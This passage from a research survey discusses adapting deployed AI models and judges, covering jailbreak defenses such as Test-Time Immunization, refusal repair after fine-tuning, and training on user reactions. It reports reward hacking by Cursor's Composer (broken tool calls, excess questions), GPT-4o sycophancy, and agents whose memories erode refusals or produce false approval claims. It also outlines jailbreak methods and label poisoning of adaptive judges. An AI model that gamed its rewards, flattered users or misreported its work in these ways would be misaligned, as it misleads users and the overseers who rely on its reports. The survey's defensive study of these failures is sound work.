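Setting λ above 1 gives the preference more influence than it has in ordinary use. Suppose response A has a log probability of −20 without the preference and −22 with it, while B has −25 and −23. At λ = 1, A wins by −22 to −23. At λ = 2, A scores 20 − 44 = −24 and B scores 25 − 46 = −21. B now wins because adding the preference made B more likely and A less likely, and the higher λ magnifies both changes.

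This method could help when a policy changes, since the text of the new policy could replace the preference. The paper's tests cover users' preferences, role-play, math and images, but not refusals. The assistant also still judges itself, so the method can only strengthen a policy that the assistant already understands and partly follows.

### Reweighting a judge with a few labels

A few labels can correct the judge instead. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) starts with a reward model that has 100 small output layers, or heads. The heads share one network and the same training data, but each starts from a different random function, so their scores can differ in cases that the data leaves unclear. For example, one head might score cautious responses higher than another does.

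When the reward model meets a new kind of request, people label a few pairs of responses to show which one is better. Each head then gets a weight that depends on its number of errors L on those pairs:

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σ exp(−Lⱼ)

With three heads that make 0, 1 and 3 errors, the exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

Suppose the first head scores a refusal one point above a harmful answer, while the other two score it one point below. With equal weights, the average difference is −0.33, so the judge ranks the harmful answer higher. With the new weights, the difference is 0.71 − 0.26 − 0.04 = 0.41, so the judge ranks the refusal higher. The update needs no gradient steps. It is also robust to some labeling mistakes, since one extra label changes the relative weight of two heads by at most a factor of e, about 2.7.

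Lee and colleagues tested the method on human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people about which of two responses was better:

| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 50.9% | 66.3% |
| Reweighted for harmlessness | 57.7% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | 73.3% | 32.1% |

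Guessing would score 50%, so the reweighted judge is still poor at recognizing harmless responses. Fine-tuning improved harmlessness judgments far more than reweighting did, but it also did more damage, leaving the judge worse than chance at recognizing helpful responses. Such a judge could push an assistant toward refusing everything.

On tests closer to refusal, adapting the judge with ten labels raised its accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% for questions that an assistant shouldn't answer, and from 82.8% to 90.3% for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. But Lee and colleagues adapted the judge separately to each test. A deployed assistant receives both kinds of request, so it would need either one set of weights that works for both or a reliable way to tell them apart. When they used a reweighted judge to select among summaries, the win rate was only slightly higher than with equal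 weights (63.5% versus 61.4%).

If all 100 heads score the harmful answer higher, reweighting them can't change the ranking. On four datasets with larger changes in the inputs, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras, the method didn't improve on equal weights. Lee and colleagues suspect that none of the heads fit the new data. The method therefore seems better suited to disagreements over preferences than to unfamiliar languages or settings.

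### Learning one user's preferences

A judge can also adapt to one user, based on pairs of responses where the user chose one and rejected the other. The easiest way is to put these pairs in the reward model's prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models that work this way use the choices. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the examples described a user with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The predictions depended on the text of the examples, but little on which response the user had preferred.

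Their alternative, P-TTT, writes the preferences into a small part of the reward model's weights. For each pair, let k⁺ and k⁻ be the model's internal activations at the end of the chosen and rejected responses, and let v be a direction associated with high reward. The update is

W_new = W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The change raises the reward of new responses that resemble the chosen one and lowers the reward of those that resemble the rejected one. For instance, suppose k⁺ is (1, 0), k⁻ is (0, 1), and a new response has activations (0.8, 0.3). Its similarity to k⁺ minus its similarity to k⁻ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If η is 0.5 and v has length 1 and points in the reward direction, the response's reward rises by 0.25, or falls by 0.25 if the labels are swapped.

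In the same label-swapping test, 78% of P-TTT's predictions changed. It also predicted users' choices more accurately. These are the results for a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for all users | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| User's pairs in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Best earlier method that updates parameters | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
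| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT was also at least 1.7 times as fast as putting the pairs in the prompt, because the model doesn't have to process them again for every new response. But the developer has to train the reward model in advance for this kind of update. The three benchmarks use constructed or simulated preferences, so real users' preferences may be harder to predict.

A choice between two responses also doesn't show how strongly the user prefers one. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a simplified transformer that infers a new user's preferences from examples in its prompt. They prove that its predictions can remain wrong for some users even with unlimited examples. Adding the time each person took to choose can remove this bias, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

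They present this as a fundamental limit of such labels, but the proof covers only a one-layer model that applies a fixed linear rule to the average of the labeled examples. Given enough varied examples, ordinary logistic regression could recover the same preferences from the same labels. The result is still relevant to P-TTT, which adds up labeled differences in a similar way, although it can learn richer features to compare.

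A judge that follows a user's labels closely is a safety risk, because someone who wants harmful instructions can mark refusals as "rejected" and harmful answers as "chosen", and P-TTT would learn that preference as readily as any other. Reweighting has the same weakness, so Lee and colleagues recommend filtering the examples and logging them. An operator could also let users adapt a judge of tone, length and style while a separate judge, which users' labels can't change, decides whether a response is safe to release.

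## Retraining on detected failures

An outside judge that corrects one response at a time has to catch the same attack every time it appears. An operator can also train the assistant on each caught failure so that it learns to refuse on its own. Because this retraining changes the weights, both its improvements and its mistakes carry over to later users.

### Test-Time Immunization

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Immunization*, retrain a model during use on the jailbreaks that have just worked against it. Their method, TIM, handles each request in five steps:

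1. The model writes its answer.
2. The system adds a "gist token", a vector trained to summarize the preceding text, after the answer. A small classifier reads the model's activations at that position and decides whether the answer is harmful.
3. If the classifier flags the answer, the system stores the request in an attack memory, paired with a standard refusal.
4. The system takes one gradient step on an adapter. The step trains the model to give the refusal to a stored attack and normal answers to a batch of 40 ordinary questions.
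5. The detector (the gist token and classifier) also trains for five steps. Its new examples are the request with the flagged answer, labeled harmful, and the same request with the refusal, labeled safe. The system mixes in examples from the detector's original training.

The ordinary questions in step 4 keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

Before deployment, the detector learns from harmful and harmless questions, each paired with harmful and acceptable answers. Refusing a harmful question counts as safe, and a harmful answer to a harmless question counts as harmful, so the detector has to judge the answer. The training data at this stage contains no jailbreaks, which lets the detector respond to attacks that nobody anticipated.

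Retraining the model could also distort the activations that the detector reads. TIM avoids this by reading them from a middle layer and placing the adapter only in later layers.

As published, the algorithm still returns the flagged answer to the user. An operator would presumably block it, since the detector has already run.

Yu and colleagues tested TIM on streams in which half the prompts were attacks. FigStep hides a harmful request as text in an image, and MM-SafetyBench combines such text with a generated picture. I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. The first three rows below are for LLaVA, a model that accepts images:

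| Attack and model | Attack success without TIM | With TIM, whole stream | With TIM, second half | Wrongful refusal without TIM | Wrongful refusal with TIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, LLaVA 7B | 100% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA 7B | 99.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA 13B | 100% | 4.8% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| I-FSJ, Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
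| I-FSJ, Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

For comparison, a fixed warning added to every prompt also stopped all the FigStep attacks, but it made LLaVA 13B refuse 51.2% of ordinary requests.

The zeros may overstate TIM's effectiveness because Yu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". TIM trains the model to produce this kind of refusal, and the test doesn't check whether harmful content follows it. TIM was also less effective against GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to a request. TIM reduced GCG's success rate from 21.5% to 7.7%.

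TIM adds a modest amount of computation. On Llama 2, the average request took 7.18 seconds without any defense, 7.21 seconds with the detector alone, and 5.49 seconds with all of TIM, including 0.67 seconds of training. The full system was faster because refusals are shorter than harmful answers, so a service that receives few attacks wouldn't save this time. If only the 14 or so successful attacks among the 1,040 prompts triggered training, each repair caused a pause of about 50 seconds.

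### Missed attacks and false alarms

If the detector misses an attack, the user gets the harmful answer and the model learns nothing from it. TIM can tolerate many misses as long as the detector catches a few attacks of each kind. On Llama 3, the I-FSJ prompts averaged 3,061 tokens, far longer than anything in the detector's training, and the detector caught only 40% of the harmful answers. Only 1.0% of the 520 attacks succeeded, so it caught about two of five harmful answers. Two updates were apparently enough to stop the rest of the attacks.

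Yu and colleagues attribute this 40% to training the detector during use, since an unadapted detector caught 18.2%. But a sample of five answers is too small to show an improvement.

A false alarm does more damage, because the system stores an ordinary question with a refusal as its correct answer. The system also labels the harmless answer as harmful in the detector's training data, which makes similar false alarms more likely. The errors accumulate again, though the original detection data and the ordinary questions counteract this.

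In one variant of TIM, the detector read the final layer, which the retraining changes. On Llama 3, this detector caught only 1.5% of harmful answers, and the model ended up refusing 19.7% of ordinary questions. Attack success still fell to 12.7%, perhaps partly because the model had become more likely to refuse any request.

The problem could grow in ordinary traffic. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, as it did on Llama 2. In 100,000 requests, there would be 100 attacks and about 100 false alarms. If the model learns to refuse the attack after 14 successes, as in the Llama 2 test, real detections would stop while false alarms continued, and the attack memory would end up with 14 real attacks and about 100 ordinary questions.

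Yu and colleagues report that results stayed stable when they varied the share of attacks. But at this rate, 520 ordinary prompts would produce at most one or two false alarms, so a test of that size couldn't reveal the build-up.

Attackers could also cause false alarms by submitting harmless requests whose answers look harmful. Isolating each user's adapter would contain the damage but also keep the protection from spreading to other users. Yu and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks, and *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that defenses that did well on fixed tests have failed once attackers could adapt to them.

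### Evidence that refusals survive fine-tuning

A model that learns to refuse a new attack from two examples probably already had most of the knowledge it needed. Research on fine-tuning supports this. Developers and customers often fine-tune an assistant on harmless data for a particular job, which can cause its refusals to break down. A few examples might be enough to restore them if fine-tuning only disconnected what safety training had taught from the model's responses, whereas relearning erased knowledge should take a lot of data.

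Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Both versions of each model then complied with none of the harmful requests tested. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the Llama version trained on 256 safety examples complied with 85.7% of harmful requests, and the version trained on about 10,000 complied with 59.6%. Training on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

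Some of these models were badly damaged in other ways. When Guo and colleagues updated all of Llama's weights on 5,000 instructions, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to between 28% and 31%, where guessing would score 25%. Few operators would want to repair such a model. The adapter-based versions are more relevant because they still scored about 64% on MMLU, and the repair barely changed that score.

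Guo and colleagues also tried to repair the models without training, by starting every response with a fixed refusal opening such as "I'm sorry". In the models fine-tuned on 100 instructions, harmful compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. They argue that the model must still have safety knowledge, because the opening contains none.

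This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any language model that has just written "I'm sorry" is likely to continue with a refusal, whether or not it recognizes the request as harmful. A good control would be to use the same opening on harmless requests. If the model refused those too, the result would be little evidence that it still recognizes harmful ones. Guo and colleagues didn't measure wrongful refusals after either repair.

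The paper's evidence from inside the model has a similar problem. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the first word of the response restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But these activations almost fully determine the next word, so copying them would transfer nearly any difference between two models. A more informative result is that refusal words still gained strength through the fine-tuned model's later layers on harmful prompts. Words that begin a compliant answer gained more, so they ended up stronger.

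Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, needed even less data. They fine-tuned models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then trained them for ten passes on one refusal of the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" Attack success changed as follows:

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
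| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The gradient condition helps explain this, because a single refusal's gradient pointed in mostly the same directions as the average gradient over many refusals. The choice of example still matters. On Llama 2, a general refusal cut attack success from 95.2% to zero, but a refusal about malware cut it only to 16.4%. Adding more safety examples made the model little safer and worse at its task.

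Scores on tasks such as math and database queries hardly changed after the one-example repair, so the models weren't refusing everything. But these tasks don't resemble harmful requests, so they wouldn't show whether the models wrongly refused borderline questions.

A repaired model can also be more fragile than the original. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) changed a fine-tuned model's adapter to make harmful text less likely while limiting the effect on ordinary tasks. This cut harmful responses in Llama 3.1 8B from 25.5% to 3.0%, close to the original model's 1.4%. When each response was forced to begin with a few words that were not a refusal, the original model gave harmful answers 47.4% of the time, the repaired one 63.0%, and the unrepaired one 78.4%. An operator who tested only ordinary harmful requests would have missed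 most of the remaining damage.

Other methods repair refusals without further training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) aims to write the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned weights. *HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and adds a classifier that sends harmful prompts to a refusal. This cut the rate of harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%.

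### What earlier training leaves behind

If the effects of safety training persist after a model stops behaving safely, more safety training should make later repair faster. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested this in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on safe responses for different lengths of time, then on unsafe responses until their safety scores returned to the starting level, and then on safe responses again. Models with more safety training in the first stage recovered faster in the third, although all the models began the third stage with nearly the same safety score.

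The models' probabilities showed the difference that the safety scores had not. In one run with Gemma 2 2B, the typical probability of each token in the safe responses was about 25% in the original model and about 35% after 1,024 steps of safety training and its reversal.

The effect works in both directions. Models that had learned to give harmful advice and then been repaired relapsed faster when exposed to harmful data again. A repaired assistant may therefore need closer monitoring than one that never failed.

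Huang and colleagues also found that refusals were easiest to undo when every training example used the same refusal text. In a simplified one-word version of their theory, a model's existing habits change the share of aligned responses, a, in proportion to

−a Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) Σ qⱼ²

where pᵢ is how often the model uses each wording when its response is aligned, and qⱼ is the same for misaligned responses. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time and its harmful answers are split evenly among ten openings. With a single refusal wording, the pull is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. With ten equally common wordings, it is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The uniform refusals face a pull toward reversal about 11 times as strong. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure these forces in real models, but refusals did erode faster after training on narrower data, even when the later training had nothing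 to do with safety.

TIM pairs every stored attack with the same refusal, which is the least durable choice by this account. Varying the refusal's wording would be an easy improvement to test.

Retraining can also hide a problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made the models misbehave on unrelated questions. Further training on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could make the models pass standard tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

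A related experiment trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixed dataset that was 20% insecure code. With the coding format, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that format, the rates were at most 0.4% and 2.1%. In a repaired model, such a gap is silent degradation, and an operator can look for it by retesting with prompts that resemble the original failures.

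### Aligned examples in the prompt

A few good examples in the prompt can sometimes restore the intended behavior without changing the weights. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, such as keeping research data so that others can check the results. The models then gave similar advice where it was inappropriate, such as for a mobile app's user data. Misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, while results on broad alignment tests changed little.

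Adding between 2 and 32 well-answered questions from the affected area to the prompt nearly eliminated the problem, except for Llama 3 8B on questions about gender equality. A written instruction to consider the context worked less well, reducing misaligned privacy answers by at most six points and sometimes making answers in the other areas worse.

Targeted examples also worked better during training. Mixing 50 examples about privacy into the fine-tuning data reliably prevented the problem, while mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples did not. By contrast, a single general refusal repaired Zhang's models. Refusing is much the same for most harmful requests, but appropriate advice about data depends on whose data it is. An operator therefore has to know which area has gone wrong before choosing the examples.

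The method is episodic, so badly chosen examples affect only the prompts that contain them. But it relies on the model's tendency to follow examples, which the I-FSJ attack also exploits.

### Inputs that safety training never covered

The models in these recovery studies had behaved well on the test questions, or had at least been trained to, before fine-tuning damaged them. Deployment shift can instead leave the weights unchanged and present inputs that safety training never covered, so there may be no earlier behavior to recover. The speed of recovery in Guo's, Zhang's and Huang's experiments is therefore only indirect evidence about retraining for new languages or new kinds of attack.

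TIM provides more direct evidence, because its attacks succeeded against unmodified models nearly every time. It shows that a model can quickly learn to refuse a new form of attack, but the model may not learn to refuse other forms. After training on FigStep, a frozen copy of the model still answered 84.3% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks. When trained on the more complex MM-SafetyBench, however, the model refused every FigStep attack. If the same holds across languages, an assistant that learns to refuse harmful requests in Swahili might still answer them in Khmer.

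Guard models, which screen an assistant's inputs or outputs, have the same weakness. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing guards blocked as few as 12% of attacks when the type of attack was missing from their training. Its guard detects unfamiliar inputs and retrains on them, and it blocked all the attacks after a median of two updates. Retraining the guard leaves the assistant's weights unchanged, so a bad update can't damage the assistant's other abilities. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also keeps the assistant fixed and stores what it learns from attacks as rules in an external memory.

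Poorly represented languages fall between these cases. Safety training may have included few examples in Khmer, but Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that models still recognize harmful requests in it. If so, training on a few refusals might be enough to restore the right response. To test this, researchers could train a model on ten refusals in Swahili, then measure how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests in Swahili and Khmer. Guo and colleagues tested mainly in English, so their results don't settle the question.

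Like any outside judge, the detector also has to recognize harmful answers under the new conditions, or it will never trigger a repair. If the developer's policy has changed, a detector trained on the old rules would flag answers that are now acceptable, and each update would train the assistant to follow the old policy more firmly.

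## Learning from users' reactions and from an agent's own experience

A detector trained before deployment can go out of date, but users keep reacting to the model's current behavior. They keep or delete its work, complain, or press a thumbs-up button. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) can also observe whether each task succeeded. This evidence comes from the shifted inputs, so it is an obvious signal for adaptation, but it only shows whether an action worked or pleased someone. An unsafe action can also complete the task and please the user.

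### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, described a system of this kind in 2026. Its model, Composer, edits files and runs commands for programmers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that developers can simulate a programmer's computer well enough for training, but simulating the programmer is much harder. They therefore trained Composer on real users' reactions, in a repeating cycle:

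1. The software records how users respond to the current version and converts those responses into rewards. One cycle draws on billions of tokens.
2. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's weights to raise the reward.
3. The company runs the new version through its tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

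A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day, continually adapting weights that many users share. The short cycle also lets each version learn entirely or almost entirely from reactions to its own behavior. Jackson and colleagues say that training on reactions to older versions would make over-optimization more likely.

The company tested the method by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures resemble the reactions the model trains on, so they are weak evidence about qualities that users don't notice.

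### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned two ways to keep its failures from counting. In one, it made invalid tool calls, the calls it uses to read files or run commands, on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call.

A broken call could score better than a real attempt because broken calls were discarded, and a discarded example counts as zero. If a success scores +1 and a failure scores −1, for example, a task that the model completes 30% of the time has an average score of −0.4. The company fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered it.

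In the other failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the editing rate dropped. The company noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

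Rewards for a whole task can also be too coarse to correct a single mistake. While training the later Composer 2.5, Cursor found that one failed tool call among hundreds barely affected the final reward. It therefore inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the faulty step and, for that step only, trained the model toward the choices the hint made more likely.

An assistant could avoid bad scores in the same way, by refusing requests if only substantive answers can lose points, or by complying if users rate refusals poorly.

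### Behavior that users can't see

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempted hack becomes a "bug report" that the company can use to improve the training system.

This is a good argument about failures that users notice, but Cursor's own examples show its limits. A programmer would probably dislike a broken tool call, yet the training system discarded that evidence. Staff discovered the excessive questions because they were monitoring the editing rate as well as the reward.

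Some failures produce no complaint. If Composer writes code that works but has a security hole, the programmer may keep it, and the edit would be rewarded as a success. Harmful requests to an assistant are worse because the people who make them would reward harmful answers, as with a judge that adapts to one user, and anyone harmed by an answer never gets to rate it. In a shared training loop, these ratings would push every user's assistant toward complying with such requests, though they may be too rare to have a large effect.

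### Behavior that users like

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update was periodic retraining, not test-time adaptation. OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year, testing each one first. But the update used the same kind of signal as Cursor's loop.

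OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the user-rating reward scores the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. The honest answer then gets the higher combined score only if the primary reward has more than 60% of the total weight.

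The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The same bias in user approval therefore affected both the model's training and the decision to release it.

Wider use exposed the problem, which partly supports Cursor's argument. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the company could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In the three days from Friday to Monday, a company releasing versions as often as Cursor could have released 14 more, each trained on reactions to the one before.

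In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model left people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Giving long-term satisfaction more weight may therefore not be enough, because a company that measured it by how often people returned would still be rewarding sycophancy.

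Real ratings show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Most users who acted on false beliefs that the assistant had endorsed kept believing them, so waiting longer for their ratings wouldn't have helped.

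Replacing raw ratings with a learned judge doesn't fully solve this either. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more distorting response higher.

### Agents that abandon trained habits

An agent can also adapt without changing its weights by keeping a record of past tasks and reading parts of it before the next one. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a record can override what the model learned in training.

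In one experiment, a model could solve math problems by writing code, which lost it 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, which lost it 0.2. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use code when appropriate, one with GRPO and one with DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each model then solved up to five easy problems before attempting a hard one, with its earlier results in the prompt. An easy problem worth 1.2 points earned the model 1.0 by reasoning alone and 0.5 with code, so the earlier results gave it a reason to skip code.

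| Model | Code use, no history | Code use, five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, no history | Accuracy on hard problems, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The trained habit of using code faded quickly, and the specially trained models lost the most accuracy. The drop in code use can't explain the whole loss, because after one round the DPO model's accuracy had fallen by 9.5 points and its code use by only 0.6.

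In another experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude. If at least four colluded, the colluders' capital grew by 20%. If fewer did, the colluders lost 20%, while those who stayed out kept what they had. Training against collusion initially cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. The rates rose again over three rounds as the agents saw collusion succeed. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion died out.

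This is weaker evidence of misalignment than the word "collusion" suggests. In the paper's example prompt, the agents decide whether to invest in a shared pool, and their stated goal is to maximize their capital. Nothing in the prompt makes investing wrong. The experiment shows that a few rounds of experience can outweigh a trained preference, but agents that learned to invest were also following their instructions. Experience doesn't always outweigh training, though. In a third experiment, on group bargaining, DPO-trained agents kept to their assigned roles through all six rounds.

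### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, measured unsafe behavior more directly. Their agents completed ordinary web tasks and stored short lessons from them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful web tasks from a benchmark called BrowserART, with the three most relevant lessons added to the prompt at each step. As a control, they replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows how often the agents carried out the harmful tasks:

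| Model | No memory | With lessons from ordinary tasks | With extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control is convincing evidence that the lessons, and not just the longer prompt, caused the increase. Retrieving more lessons made GPT-4o less safe, and no model returned to its original level as the memory grew. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lessons explaining how to complete tasks but rarely when to decline them. Khattar and colleagues found that training on ordinary instructions raised harmful compliance, which may have a similar cause.

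Some of the increase reflects greater ability, not necessarily greater willingness to do harm. In tests with simulated household tasks, 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's newly unsafe cases occurred mainly because the lessons fixed a formatting problem that had previously blocked the action.

When the agents' memory included refusals of harmful tasks, harmful behavior rose much less, even if the memory also contained harmful tasks that the agent had completed. But GPT-4o then succeeded at fewer ordinary tasks, apparently because it refused too often. An operator who accepts this lower success rate might still use stored refusals to restore aligned behavior without retraining.

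### Rules and tools that an agent writes for itself

An agent's memory can include standing rules and programs as well as lessons. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested these in a simulated personal assistant with 89 files of a fictional user's email, finances, health records and other data. Each of the benchmark's 48 sequences has five tasks the agent can learn from, followed by five that test its safety. Depending on the sequence, the agent could rewrite its instruction files, its memory or its tools and skills. Its weights never changed, and no attacker was involved.

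One agent, based on Kimi K2.5, wrote a rule to assume standard delegation thresholds whenever a task needed approval. Later, the user asked for an email telling a vendor coordinator that a record was still pending, but the agent's email claimed that internal approvals were complete. Other cases are less clear-cut. In one, the user explicitly asked the agent to include insurance numbers and banking details in a note to a friend about dinner. The agent complied, and the benchmark counted this as a failure.

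An automated search rewrote the safety tests to find cases where only the learning agent failed. Across three models, the learning agents failed 43.9% of the 720 tests, while identical agents that couldn't learn failed none. The search exaggerated this difference. Across all 3,435 versions it tried, the learning agents failed 32.2% of the time and the others 24.3%. This gap of about eight points still comes from a search for failures, so it doesn't estimate how often agents would fail in ordinary use.

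Learning also raised the share of the 720 test tasks that the agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. An operator who tracked only task completion would have approved most of the updates.

Changes to tools and skills led to failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instruction files and 37.1% for memory. One tool, for instance, left sensitive details visible unless the agent asked it to hide them. Such a fault can be hard to spot in the agent's reasoning because the harm occurs when the tool runs.

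### Undoing changes to weights and memory

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that changed their weights with agents that changed their memory. Qwen2.5-7B models that trained themselves on coding tasks they had generated became gradually less safe over 200 steps. In a customer-service simulation, an agent with memory behaved consistently until round 60, when its behavior suddenly worsened. It had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The researchers tested only ten requests every ten rounds, so the exact timing is uncertain.

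An agent's memory can damage its alignment as much as retraining can. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, but only 54.4% after three rounds of storing strategies from ordinary programming tasks. The weights never changed, so deleting the stored strategies would restore the original refusals, but it would also undo any gains in programming. Shao and colleagues tried to keep those gains by telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. Refusals rose to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

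A change to a model's weights isn't stored as a separate entry that the operator can delete. In a loop like Cursor's, the effect of one misleading reaction mixes with the effects of billions of other tokens. The operator can either return to an earlier version, losing every later improvement, or train the model further. When Shao and colleagues gave one of the self-trained models further safety training, its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

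Deleting only an agent's harmful memories is harder than deleting all its memories. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that each update may look reasonable on its own, while the loss of safety is visible only over a longer period. Das and colleagues could trace failures to an agent's learning as a whole, but not to a particular rule or tool. To trace a failure to one rule or tool, an operator would have to compare the agent with a copy that differs only in that item.

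An operator also has to delete a bad lesson from an agent's memory before using the agent's records to train the next version of the model. Once training has put the lesson into the weights, deleting the original entry no longer removes it.

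## Detecting harmful updates and undoing them

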